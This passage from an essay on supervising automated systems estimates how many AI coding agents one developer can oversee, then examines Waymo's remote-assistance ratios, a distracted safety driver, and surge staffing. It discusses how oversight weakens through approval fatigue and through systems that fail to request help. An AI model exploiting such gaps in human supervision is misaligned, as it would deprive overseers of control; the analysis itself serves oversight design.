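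If each agent runs for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, a developer can handle a fan-out of 18/2 + 1 = 10 agents. The 1 is the agent the developer is currently helping. Ten is a ceiling, because it leaves the developer no free time. At 70% utilisation, the number falls to 7.

Requests arrive at irregular intervals. If running and intervention times are exponentially distributed, as in the earlier queue, an agent waits about 4 minutes for help with ten agents and about 2 minutes with seven. The intervention time must also include time to understand what the agent has been doing. If that adds a minute, the ceiling drops from 10 agents to 7, and the developer can supervise fewer than five at 70% utilisation.

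The formula gives a higher fan-out when developers supervise less carefully. A developer who approved every request after a 30-second glance would have a fan-out of 37. Even with seven agents, the developer answers about 20 requests an hour and could easily develop approval fatigue.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

According to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), the robotaxi company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The number on the road per agent was lower because some cars were parked or charging.

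Waymo's ride figures avoid this problem. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide more than 400,000 rides in that time. The agents therefore have less than 1.8 minutes per ride on average, including idle time and the work of the team that responds to crashes.

One agent can cover so many cars because agents don't watch them continuously. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how a car requests advice when it meets an ambiguous situation and usually gets an answer within seconds. The agents don't drive the cars, which resolve most of these questions on their own and can reject the advice.

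Continuous watching isn't reliable either, even when each person watches only one car. The European Union paper describes a crash involving an Uber test vehicle whose safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that she was too distracted to act in time, and that Uber's system didn't do enough to detect such distraction.

Relying on the car to request help has a different weakness, because the car won't send a request if it doesn't detect a problem. The European Union paper's list of flawed assumptions includes the belief that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations. Random checks of journeys without a help request could reveal problems the car missed, just as the lender's audit tests its risk scores.

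Whether 43 vehicles per agent is reasonable depends on how often cars need help and for how long. If an intervention takes one minute and an agent is busy 70% of the time, the agent can help each car about once an hour. If only half the fleet is driving, the agent can help each of those cars about every half hour. Seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, answered questions from US Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often its remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

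The companies also differ in response times and required qualifications, so one company's ratio would be a poor standard for another. The *Remote assistance investigation report* (2026) from Senator Markey's office argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when a car has no safety driver.

An average ratio is also a poor guide to staffing for an emergency that affects many cars at once. If traffic lights failed across a city and 300 cars asked for help in the same minute, 70 human agents would need more than four minutes to answer them all, even if each request took only a minute. A coding agent can usually wait that long without harm, but a car stopped at a junction may block traffic or an ambulance. A company should staff for the largest surge it can reasonably expect and make sure that cars can stop somewhere safe while they wait.
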